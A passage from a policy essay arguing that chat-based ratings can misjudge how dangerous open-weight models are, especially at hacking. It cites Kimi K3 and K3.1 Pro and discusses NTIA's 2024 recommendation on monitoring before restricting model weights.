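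The other error is believing that open-weight models are far behind when they have nearly caught up. Defenders who make this error will put off repairs that they have only months to make. Developers may publish weights without a worst-case test, and they can't take the weights back when they discover the mistake.

A chat rating can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Kimi K3's rating suggested parity where there was none, while K3.1 Pro's did not reflect a large gain in hacking ability. Assuming that open-weight models are always more dangerous than their ratings suggest, or always less, would correct one of these errors and worsen the other.

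NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't justify restricting weights "at this time". It recommended monitoring each risk against indicators and thresholds set in advance, and intervening once the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. The evidence has changed a great deal since then, especially on hacking, but a weak signal is still enough to justify a test that takes little effort. Banning a release, or publishing weights that can't be taken back, still requires direct evidence of what people could do with the model, including after they modify it.
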